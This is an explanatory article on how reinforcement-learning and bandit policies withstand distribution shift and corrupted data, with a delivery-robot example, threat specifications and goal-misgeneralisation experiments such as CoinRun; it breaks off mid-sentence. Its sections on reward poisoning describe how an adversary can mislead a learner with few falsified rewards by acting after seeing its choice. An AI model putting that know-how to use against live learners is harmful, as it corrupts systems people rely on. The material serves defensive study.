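# Robustness of reinforcement-learning and bandit policies to distribution shift and corrupted data, and how it is evaluated

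## Policies, returns and regret, and how shift differs from corruption

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning about choosing actions in sequence. A learner tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions, called a policy, to increase its total reward. Researchers have trained policies for games, robots and dialogue systems, and the method is attractive in medicine and driving, where mistakes do more harm. The bandit problem is a simpler version in which repeated choices do not affect one another, such as which advertisement to show to the next visitor to a website.

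A policy is robust to the extent that it keeps earning reward when the assumptions behind its training fail. They can fail through distribution shift, where the environment in use differs from the one in training, or through corruption, where part of the data is false. Both can lead a policy to the wrong action, but the remedies differ.

### States, rewards and value

The standard model of sequential decision-making is the Markov decision process. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) define it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid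 s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Often the policy receives only an observation of the state, such as a camera image, and this observation can be wrong even when the state itself has not changed.

Take a delivery robot that stands at a depot and has to bring a parcel to an office one floor up. It can take a ramp, which gets it there in one step with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it back at the depot. Or it can take a long corridor, which always gets it there but needs two steps. Delivery earns 10 points and ends the run, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

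The return is the discounted sum of rewards in one run:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

By the corridor the return is always $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. By the ramp it depends on luck: 10 if the first attempt works, 9 if the second does, 8.1 if the third does. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and the Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

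$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

For a robot that always takes the ramp, the expected immediate reward is 8, and with probability 0.2 the robot faces the same problem again one step later. So $V = 8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 \times V$, which gives a value of about 9.76, higher than the corridor's.

To find the best policy, write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies

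$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

Value iteration starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ about 22 passes are enough to cut it to a tenth. The best policy then takes the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

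All of this takes $P$ as given. A policy that is optimal for one $P$ may be poor for another. In the example, the ramp is the better route only if its success rate is above about 0.47. Robust methods replace the average over next states with a worst case.

Errors are also more harmful in sequential decisions than in classification, because they change what the policy sees next. If a program mislabels a photograph, the next photograph is unaffected, but if a robot takes a wrong turn, everything it sees afterwards is different. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a policy that learns to copy an expert and errs with probability $\eta$ per step in the situations the expert visits. Over a run of $H$ steps, the best possible general bound on the number of mistakes grows as $H^2\eta$. If the learner can also act on its own policy and have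 the expert label the situations it reaches, the bound grows only as $H\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, the first bound is 100 mistakes, so every step could be wrong, while the second is one mistake. The first is larger because a single error can carry the policy into situations absent from its training data, where the 1% error rate no longer holds, and it may not recover before the run ends. A small disturbance can therefore do disproportionate harm, although these are worst cases and errors do less damage in many tasks.

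### Bandits and regret

Some decisions do not affect the situations that follow. Suppose the robot, on arrival, sends each customer one of three messages and earns 1 if the customer comes to the door within a minute. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic bandit problem, in which the learner picks one of a fixed set of actions, or arms, in every round and receives a reward drawn from that arm's unknown distribution. The learner sees the reward of only the arm it picked, so it has to use some rounds to explore arms that may turn out worse. In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees some information before choosing, such as whether the address is an office or a home, and the best arm may depend on that information.

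The usual score for a learner that must explore while it works is regret, the reward lost by comparison with always acting optimally. Chi and colleagues write it over $K$ episodes, where an episode is one run from start to finish, $s^k$ is the starting state of episode $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the policy the learner used in it:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V^*(s^k)-V^{\pi_k}(s^k)\Big]$$

With one decision per episode, this is the regret of a contextual bandit, with the context in the place of the state. Remove the context as well and it becomes the plain bandit formula for $T$ rounds, where $\mu_a$ is the mean reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ the highest of these means, and $a_t$ the arm chosen in round $t$:

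$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\big)$$

Suppose the three messages succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. If the robot sends the 0.5 message 100 times and the 0.4 message 50 times over 1,000 deliveries, its regret is $100 \times 0.2 + 50 \times 0.3 = 35$.

Learners are judged by how fast their regret grows with the number of episodes, $K$. A learner that never improves loses the same amount in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to $K$. For a process with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ once $K$ is large. Chi and colleagues describe an algorithm that reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors. At that rate, quadrupling the number of episodes halves the average loss per episode.

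Guarantees of this kind assume that the feedback is accurate. Slivkins also covers rewards that an adversary sets, either freely or within a cap on their total change, but in those models the learner still collects the reward it observes. Under corruption, the observed reward can differ from the one collected, as when the customer came out at once but the learner receives a record that nobody came.

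### Online and offline learning

In online learning, the policy acts, the learner updates it on the resulting data, and the new policy acts again. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, whose clipped objective removes the incentive for large changes to the policy. PPO needs fresh data for each round of updates. Off-policy algorithms need less new data because they store and reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced one such algorithm, SAC, which maximises reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are.

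In offline learning, the data is fixed before training starts. Another decision-maker, called the behaviour policy, produced it, and the new policy does not act until training is over. Levine and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where nobody would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients, but hospitals have records of what doctors did and what followed. Because an offline learner cannot test its estimates by acting, if it overrates an action, the mistake remains until deployment, whereas an online learner would try the action and find out.

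### Three problems that look alike

Suppose the robot now learns offline from a log of a thousand attempts on the ramp and many corridor trips. It can go wrong in three ways.

Under **distribution shift**, the data is accurate, but it describes a different environment from the one where the policy is used. The log correctly records that eight in ten ramp attempts succeeded, but in winter the ramp is wet and the success rate drops to 0.4. The dry building, where the policy trained, is the nominal environment.

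**Corruption.** The ramp stays dry and the environment does not change. But a faulty sensor, or a person with access to the log, has caused half of the successful ramp attempts to be recorded as failures, so the log shows a false success rate of 0.4.

**Thin coverage.** The building also has a goods lift, which either gets the robot to its destination in one step or leaves it at the depot. The log contains only two lift trips, both successful, but the lift's real success rate is 0.3. The learner therefore estimates the lift's value at 10 points and sends the robot to the lift, even though the environment has not changed and no record is false.

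| Problem | Success rate in the log | True rate in use | Route taken | Value earned | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | ramp 0.8 | ramp 0.4 | ramp | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Corruption | ramp 0.4 | ramp 0.8 | corridor | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Thin coverage | lift 1.0 | lift 0.3 | lift | 8.1 | 9.8 |

More data of the same kind helps only with coverage. A few dozen more lift trips would show how well the lift works, but ten thousand more trips on a dry ramp would still give a success rate of 0.8, and ten thousand more with the same share of false entries would still give 0.4. The log alone also can't be used to tell which problem is present. A ramp success rate of 0.4 fits a wet ramp with accurate records as well as a dry ramp with false ones, and telling them apart requires knowing or assuming something about the building or the sensor.

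The literature does not separate these problems. Chi and colleagues and Levine and colleagues both use "distribution shift" or "distributional shift" for the gap between the behaviour policy's data and what a new policy would encounter, even if the environment has not changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, argue for a narrower use. They say a shift requires a change in some mechanism that generates the interaction, and that a policy entering regions its dataset barely covers has a data problem. This distinction helps in choosing a defence, because a method that copes with thin data may not help when the environment changes, such as when a ramp gets wet. Some cases are still borderline. If a camera starts to misreport a robot's position after deployment, the data are false, but Wibowo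 and colleagues would class this as a shift because the observation mechanism has changed.

Thin coverage does more damage than ordinary sampling error because the learner maximises over estimated values. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, point out that the $\max$ in the equation for $Q^*$ ranges over all actions, including those the dataset lacks, and that the estimates for these can be badly wrong. The maximum tends to select overestimates, which the Bellman equation then passes back to earlier states.

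The usual answer is pessimism: mark down the value of any action in proportion to how little is known about it. Chi and colleagues give a version that subtracts a penalty $b(s,a)$ at every step of value iteration,

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\max\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')-b(s,a),\;0\Big\}$$

where $\hat P$ holds the transition frequencies in the dataset and $\hat V(s')$ is the highest $\hat Q$ in state $s'$. The penalty shrinks as the number of records $N(s,a)$ grows, roughly as $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. With a penalty of $5/\sqrt{N}$, picked for the sake of the example, the lift with its two trips falls from 10 to about 6.5, while the ramp with its thousand attempts falls only from 9.8 to 9.6. The robot takes the ramp.

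Pessimism hurts performance when the rarely tried action is the best one. Chi and colleagues measure this risk with a coefficient $C^*$, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often the optimal policy visits a pair and how often the dataset contains it. If the optimal policy spends a tenth of its (discounted) time on a pair that makes up one record in a thousand, $C^*$ is at least 100. The number of records needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C^*$, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better. The dataset therefore needs to cover only the pairs that the optimal policy would visit. In practice, nobody can compute $C^*$ from the log, because that would require already knowing the optimal policy.

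Other offline methods keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), proposed by Kostrikov and colleagues, evaluates only actions that occur in the dataset. It estimates the value of the best of these actions with an asymmetric squared error that gives more weight to high values than to low ones. Robust methods add their own mechanisms to a standard algorithm, called the base learner, which is often PPO, SAC or IQL.

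Caution about rare actions does not protect against false records. The penalty in the pessimistic equation depends on the number of records and how much their outcomes vary, not on whether the records are true. If someone adds a thousand invented successes for the goods lift to the log, the penalty on the lift drops to about 0.16 and the robot takes the lift again.

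## Stating what may change and by how much

The delivery robot needs different defences against a wet ramp and a log containing fabricated lift trips, so its builder has to decide what to expect before choosing a method. A threat specification records that decision by stating what may change, when, and by how much. Any later claim that the policy is robust applies only to those conditions.

### Five components and three regimes

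Wibowo and colleagues start from a single step of interaction, with state $s$, observation $o$, action $a$, next state $s'$ and reward $r$. The joint probability of these five things is a product:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

A separate mechanism produces each factor, and each can change while the others stay the same. The state has its own mechanism only at the start of an episode, because the transitions produce later states.

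| Component | Factor | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | $p(s_0)$ | It starts from a different depot |
| Observation | $p(o\mid s)$ | Someone knocks the camera out of line |
| Policy implementation | $p(a\mid s,o)$ | A cheaper chip rounds the policy's numbers |
| Transitions | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | The ramp is wet |
| Reward | $p(r\mid s,a,s')$ | A delivery earns 5 points instead of 10 |

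The change can come between training and use, after the policy has stopped learning. It can also come during use, while the policy is still learning, or at both times. This timing, called the regime, matters because a policy that no longer learns must rely on what it has already learned, while one that still learns can recover, so the result also includes how quickly it recovers. Wibowo and colleagues propose a shift adaptation score for this, and define a shift specification as a regime plus the changed components.

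Deciding whether a change is a shift, and in which component, takes some care. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule are not a shift unless the rule itself changes, for example to two cells per step. Wibowo and colleagues count noise added to a motor command as a transition shift, because $a$ stands for the action the policy chose. They classify a new background colour as an initial-state shift and a new camera angle as an observation shift, so two tests of "visual robustness" may involve shifts in different components.

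Two changes can also hide each other. Suppose a robot starts on the left of a room 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored. The first image still shows the robot on the left 70% of the time, so a monitor that checks only the images would find nothing wrong until the robot moved.

A policy that is robust to one combination of regime and component may not be robust to another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published tests of image-based policies for a robot hand. Under the harder change of colours, the PIE-G method lost about 30% of its training success rate and SGQN lost 64%. Under the harder change of camera view, PIE-G lost 81% and SGQN lost 43%. The percentages are approximate because the training figures came from digitised curves, but the ranking clearly reverses.

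They found a similar reversal in their own experiment, where policies crossed a grid and kept learning after a change. When the obstacles began to move, the average success rate of DQN, an algorithm that learns action values with a neural network, fell from 0.96 to 0.80, and PPO's fell from 0.73 to 0.46. When the field of view shifted by one cell, DQN's fell to 0.44, while PPO's rose slightly to 0.76. These numbers are rough because each condition had five runs. Robustness may sometimes carry over from one component to another, but this needs to be tested.

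### Where the disturbance enters

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, describe the same problem in a form closer to code. Their Disrupted-MDP is an ordinary Markov decision process with added functions, called disruptors, that alter what passes between policy and environment. One step runs as follows:

1. The observation-disruptor turns the true state $s_t$ into $\tilde s_t=D_s(s_t)$ and the true reward $r_t$ into $\tilde r_t=D_r(r_t)$.
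2. The policy chooses $a_t$ on the basis of $\tilde s_t$.
3. The action-disruptor turns $a_t$ into $\tilde a_t=D_a(a_t)$, which the environment executes.
4. The environment responds according to $P$ and $r$, which the environment-disruptor may have moved away from the nominal $P^0$ and $r^0$.

The objective sums the true rewards $r(s_t,\tilde a_t)$, so a false reward reading can mislead the learner but is not itself counted in the learner's score. This separates two problems that Wibowo and colleagues place under one reward component. One is corruption, in which $D_r$ falsifies the recorded reward, and the other is a shift, in which the true reward function $r$ changes.

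A disruptor can add random noise or choose the most harmful disturbance within a bound. The environment-disruptor can also change the robot's body, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5, or disturb it from outside with wind or a second arm that gets in the way. Any of these can happen at every step, once per episode or at intervals. Gu and colleagues also distinguish tests in which the disruptor was active during training from tests in which it is new to the policy. A report that omits this distinction is hard to interpret, since a test with a noisy sensor is much easier for a policy that was trained with one.

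### A test condition that others can repeat

"We added sensor noise" is too vague to reproduce. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, describe each test condition with seven fields:

- **Source:** where the disturbance enters, such as observation.
- **Factor:** the quantity it alters, such as a joint-angle reading.
- **Mode:** how the software constructs it, for example as random noise, a fixed offset or an attack on the policy.
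- **Magnitude:** how far it departs from nominal, in stated units.
- **Resampling rule:** whether the software redraws the value every step, redraws it every episode or leaves it fixed.
- **Schedule (optional):** how the magnitude changes over time.
- **Seed:** the number that makes the random draws repeatable.

The resampling rule, which sets how often an error is redrawn, is easy to overlook. If a sensor error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is independent at every step, averaging 100 readings reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. If the error is an offset that lasts the whole episode, averaging does not reduce it. The schedule also matters. Chen and colleagues test both a motor that works at 80% strength from the start and one that weakens to 80% over 1,000 steps.

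Their sources are dynamics, observation, action, reward or cost, latency and semantics. Latency covers late sensor readings, late commands and an irregular control rate. It is hard to describe one step at a time because, with a delay of $\delta$ steps, the environment executes $a_{t-\delta}$, so the next state depends on a command that the present state may not record. Semantic shift changes the scene or the task, as when someone moves the goal or swaps the colours of two objects. Older lists often omit latency and semantic shift, but Chen and colleagues credit a 2020 suite with latency tests and credit Gu and colleagues with semantic tests. None of the six earlier libraries and benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' comparison tests both.

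Scores reported by severity level also need the size of the change at each level, because the same level can mean different changes in different tasks. Chen and colleagues number their levels from Q1, the mildest, to Q4. Q1 multiplies motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1 for a simulated one-legged hopper, but by 0.4 in one of their maze tasks.

### How many records are false, and what the adversary knows

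For a fixed dataset, the corruption rate $\epsilon$ gives the amount of false data but not how the adversary chose it. In Huber's contamination model, which *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) sets beside stronger ones, every record comes from the mixture

$$(1-\epsilon)\,P+\epsilon\,Q$$

where $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ is any distribution the adversary likes. The adversary picks $Q$ without seeing the genuine records and can only add false ones. Their number varies by chance around $\epsilon n$ in a dataset of $n$ records.

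The strong contamination model allows a more powerful adversary. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) defines this adversary as one that inspects all $n$ genuine records and then replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of them with arbitrary records.

The strong adversary and Huber's model differ most on rare events. Suppose 50 of 1,000 logged robot trips ended in a crash, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. The strong adversary can replace exactly those 50 records so that the log shows no crashes. Under Huber's model with the same crash rate, about 48 genuine crash records remain on average, whatever the adversary adds. The names are not entirely settled. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) calls Huber's model itself "a strong contamination model", so the definition behind any guarantee is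 worth checking.

For online bandits, the usual measure is the corruption budget from *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018). With $r_t(a)$ the true reward of arm $a$ in round $t$ and $\tilde r_t(a)$ the altered one,

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a\big|\tilde r_t(a)-r_t(a)\big|$$

The corruption level $C$ is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward, even if the learner picks a different arm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an adversary who alters 50 rounds can make $C$ at most 50. That is 5% of a run of 1,000 rounds but only 0.005% of a run of a million, so $C$ is hard to interpret without the number of rounds, $T$.

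In this model, the adversary sees the true rewards and the learner's past choices but must act before the learner draws its arm for the round. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) studies an adversary that acts after the draw. Suppose the robot's best doorstep message succeeds with probability 0.7, and an adversary wants it to look like 0.4, worse than the alternative at 0.5. The adversary must erase 0.3 successes per round on average. If it cannot see the robot's choice, it has to do this in every round, erasing about 3,000 successes over 10,000 rounds. If it can see the choice, it acts only when the robot sends the best message, which the robot soon stops doing. If the robot sends that message 50 times, the adversary erases about 15 successes.

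The total corruption such an attack needs generally drops from the order of $T$ to the order of $\log T$, or to another amount that grows more slowly than $T$, depending on the learner's algorithm. Choosing actions at random, a common protection for bandit learners, no longer helps, because the adversary acts after seeing which action was drawn.

The specification should also include whether the learner knows $C$. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats both cases, and notes that regret could be defined with the altered rewards instead of the true ones. For the robot, regret should use the true rewards, because a customer who came to the door received the parcel even if the reward was altered.

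### Choosing the size

Many robust methods take the size of a shift as the radius $\rho$ of an uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the set for each state and action as

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}(\rho)=\{\,p : D(p,\,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a))\le\rho\,\}$$

where $P_0$ is the nominal model and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. (Many papers write $\epsilon$ for the radius, which invites confusion with the corruption rate.) A radius means nothing without its $D$. Under total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, the wet ramp with its success rate of 0.4 lies 0.4 away from the dry one at 0.8.

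The best way to set the size of a change is to measure it on the real system. Chen and colleagues found from a two-armed robot's hardware logs that commands arrived 83 milliseconds late with noise of 0.020 radians. Both values fell at Q2 on their scale, so they knew which of their tests were milder than reality and which were harsher.

Without measurements, builders use ranges chosen by experts, which vary widely. In the two earlier robotics projects that Chen and colleagues adapt, the multipliers for link mass run from 0.81 to 1.17 in one and from 0.03 to 32 in the other. A real arm rarely weighs 32 times its modeled mass, so the wider range is not a realistic estimate of hardware error.

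A third basis is statistical. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the uncertainty set as all the transition models that are plausible given the data, with a radius that can depend on the number of observations. If 800 of 1,000 ramp attempts succeed, a 95% interval for the success rate extends about 0.025 either side of 0.8. If 8 of 10 succeed, it extends about 0.25. This radius covers only sampling error, so it shrinks towards zero as the log grows, while the wet ramp stays 0.4 away.

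If the environment has changed several times before, the builder can use the size of past changes. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which concerns optimisation under forecasts and not reinforcement learning, fits the radius to a high quantile $\tau$ of past forecast errors $e$ with the loss

$$\ell_\tau(e,\rho)=(\tau-\mathbf 1\{e\le\rho\})(e-\rho)$$

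With $\tau=0.95$, the penalty for a radius that falls short of an error is 19 times the penalty for one that exceeds it by the same amount. For the ramp, one would measure the success rate every month for a few years and choose a radius that covers 95% of the departures from the nominal rate. That radius would still give no protection against a change larger than any on record.

A radius that is too small leaves the policy vulnerable to shift, while one that is too large sacrifices reward for unnecessary protection. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) measured both effects in a small coordination game. Without robust training, the average return was 0.366 in the nominal environment and 0.037 under a large shift. Training with a radius of 0.1 raised the return under the shift to 0.214, and a radius of 0.2 raised it to 0.254,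 but larger radii added little. The nominal return fell only to between 0.33 and 0.35. A moderate radius therefore improved the return under the shift much more than it reduced the nominal return, though the evidence is three training runs per setting in one game.

A robust policy can lose more than it gains. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) names overly conservative policies as the main drawback of the usual distance-based sets. The delivery robot, for example, switches from the ramp to the corridor once the radius exceeds about 0.33, because the worst-case rate for the ramp then falls below the break-even rate of 0.47. The switch gains 0.3 points per delivery when the ramp is wet and loses nearly 0.8 when it is dry, so it raises the average score only if the ramp is wet on more than about 70% of deliveries. A builder can find such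 switching points by computing the policy at several radii. Between those points, the exact radius doesn't affect the policy.

### A walking robot

The table specifies the threat to a humanoid robot that trains in simulation and does not learn after delivery, so the regime is between training and use. The magnitudes come from Chen and colleagues, who use them for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. The resampling rules, except the one for the push, are assumptions for this example.

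| Source | Factor | Range in training | Harsher test | Redrawn in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Ground friction | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.1 | Each episode |
| Dynamics | Mass of body parts | ×0.7 to ×1.3 | ×1.5 | Each episode |
| Dynamics | Centre of mass | Up to 0.1 m off | 0.15 m off | Each episode |
| Dynamics | Push | 1 m/s | None | Every 5 s, random direction |
| Action | Torque noise | ±10% of the limit | 20% | Each step |
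| Latency | Command delay | 20 to 60 ms | 80 ms | Each episode |

The disturbances vary randomly in training. The harsher tests use fixed values, except for torque noise, which stays random, and only the push follows a schedule. Every condition runs with the same 20 seeds. Another condition applies all the disturbances together, because they can occur at the same time on a real robot.

The list omits sensor error. The builder should add a row for it, perhaps starting with the noise that Chen and colleagues use for their hopper, which is a tenth of each reading's normal spread. If the robot's computer runs the policy at lower precision than the simulator did, the policy implementation also changes and needs its own row. Without these rows, a good result would not show that the policy tolerates sensor error or lower precision.

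### A recommendation bandit

A hypothetical news site shows each visitor one article, earns a reward of 1 for each genuine click, and expects a million visits. A publisher might run many fake accounts to promote its own articles. Pollatos and colleagues name this method, known as a Sybil attack, as a threat to recommender systems. Past audits traced 0.5% of the site's visits to fake accounts, and the site doubles that figure to 1% for safety.

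| Threat | When | What the adversary knows | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| False clicks reach the live learner | During use | The article shown, before responding | $C=10{,}000$ |
| False records enter the log for retraining | Before each retraining | The whole log | $\epsilon=0.01$ |
| Readers' interests change | During use | No adversary | Click rates move by up to 0.02 a week |

The live learner faces an adversary who acts after it does. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) points out that a malicious user sees the recommendation before deciding what feedback to give. Corrupting one per cent of a million visits affects 10,000 rewards, each by at most 1, so the corruption budget is 10,000. The learner knows this bound but not the actual amount of corruption, and the site measures regret in genuine clicks.

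Fake accounts can add records to the log but cannot delete any, as in Huber's model. However, their owner can watch the recommendations and adapt, which Huber's adversary cannot do. The strong model covers this, and also an employee who can edit the database.

Changing interests need their own row because the clicks are genuine. The site takes the figure of 0.02 from its old logs, which show only how readers responded to the old policy. The figure may be too low because, as Pollatos and colleagues point out, a recommender's policy can itself change what its users like.

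## Testing how the undefended policy fails

The first test is to train a policy with the base learner alone, then run it in the nominal environment and under each condition in the threat specification. The drop in return shows which conditions need a defence and gives a baseline for judging any defence added later, but it does not show why the policy failed. The policy may have lost its competence, so that it gets stuck or acts at random, or it may be as competent as before but pursue the wrong goal, which is known as goal misgeneralisation.

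*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures, breakdown and competent pursuit of the wrong goal, in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When its view was turned upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When a new partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. It scored far worse than a random policy, and better vision would not have fixed the problem. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal can therefore reduce reward more than a breakdown does.

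### The CoinRun experiment

In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the level. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

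To separate the two failures, they counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and goal misgeneralisation when it reached the end without the coin. They measured capability failures on levels like those in training and goal misgeneralisation on levels with the coin moved. A builder should count both outcomes in both settings, because many shifts also reduce capability.

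Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels was enough to make goal misgeneralisation much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. That was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in new levels.

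Both experiments need a control, because an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, but a scripted policy that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. For a closer control, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and ran the same trained agent, whose reward hardly changed. In a similar comparison, however, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than one that ignored it completely would have, so the coin may still have some effect on the agent's behaviour.

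### Why the training score cannot reveal the goal

In the original training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" require the same actions and earn the same reward. The reward function is correct and the data is accurate, but both goals fit them, which is called underspecification. An agent with either goal gets the same score on the training levels and on new levels from the same generator, so these scores cannot show which goal it learned. That depends on which goal is easier to learn with the given network and algorithm, and partly on chance.

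Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put this formally. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the reward for a proxy goal such as reaching the end, and $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ the value of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

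$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy can avoid any loss on the other levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. Training rarely finds the exact optimum and stops within some margin $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, as when 1% of levels are distinguishing and the margin is 0.02, the proxy policy is within that margin and training can end there. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the proxy policy can lose more than $C$ on average.

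The same authors measured how large the share of distinguishing levels must be in practice by training PPO agents on three maze games with randomly drawn levels. In two of the games, the agents pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, while in the third about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

They also tried training methods that search for levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, these methods prevented the failure at 1%, but ordinary training did not. In a game about keys and chests, however, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the achievable return was wrong.

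### Separating features that always occurred together

Only distinguishing levels can show which goal a policy has, so the builder has to make some:

1. List the features that accompanied reward throughout training, such as a position, a colour or the presence of a partner.
2. Build levels where the intended goal is in one place and the suspected proxy in another, and leave everything else as it was.
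3. Count how often the policy reaches the intended goal, the proxy, or neither.
4. Run the same levels with the goal invisible, to find how often the policy reaches it by accident.

If every training delivery went to the last door in the corridor, for example, the robot's builder would test it by addressing parcels to the third door. Parcels left at the last door would suggest that the robot had learned the wrong goal, while parcels that arrived nowhere would suggest that it had lost competence. Mapping the results also helps, because a map shows where a policy goes wrong and an average does not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept one maze layout and starting point fixed, moved the cheese through 122 positions and coloured each square by the agent's return.

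A single test may leave several explanations for a policy's behavior open. The CoinRun agent could have been heading right, or heading for the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, so "move right" was the better description. PPO also trains a critic to estimate future reward. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin used to be, so its estimates were a poor guide to what the policy would do.

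It is also hard to guess which feature a policy will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, tested each on 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape usually outweighed colour. Both teams used PPO with convolutional networks, a standard design for images, so a builder should test which features a policy follows rather than assume that colour or shape will dominate.

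The choices in Brown and Young's mazes were at least consistent. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ as

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest, so testing a sample of pairs may be enough to predict most of the others. Most of the agents had trained on one goal and then another, and they still favoured features of the first goal after the second stage. If a builder fine-tunes an existing policy, the list in step 1 should include features from its earlier training. The evidence comes from one kind of maze and one architecture, with a single training run per agent.

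### How small errors add up over a run

A policy with the right goal can still fail because it makes small mistakes. If it errs with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of what happened before, the chance of an error-free run of 100 steps is

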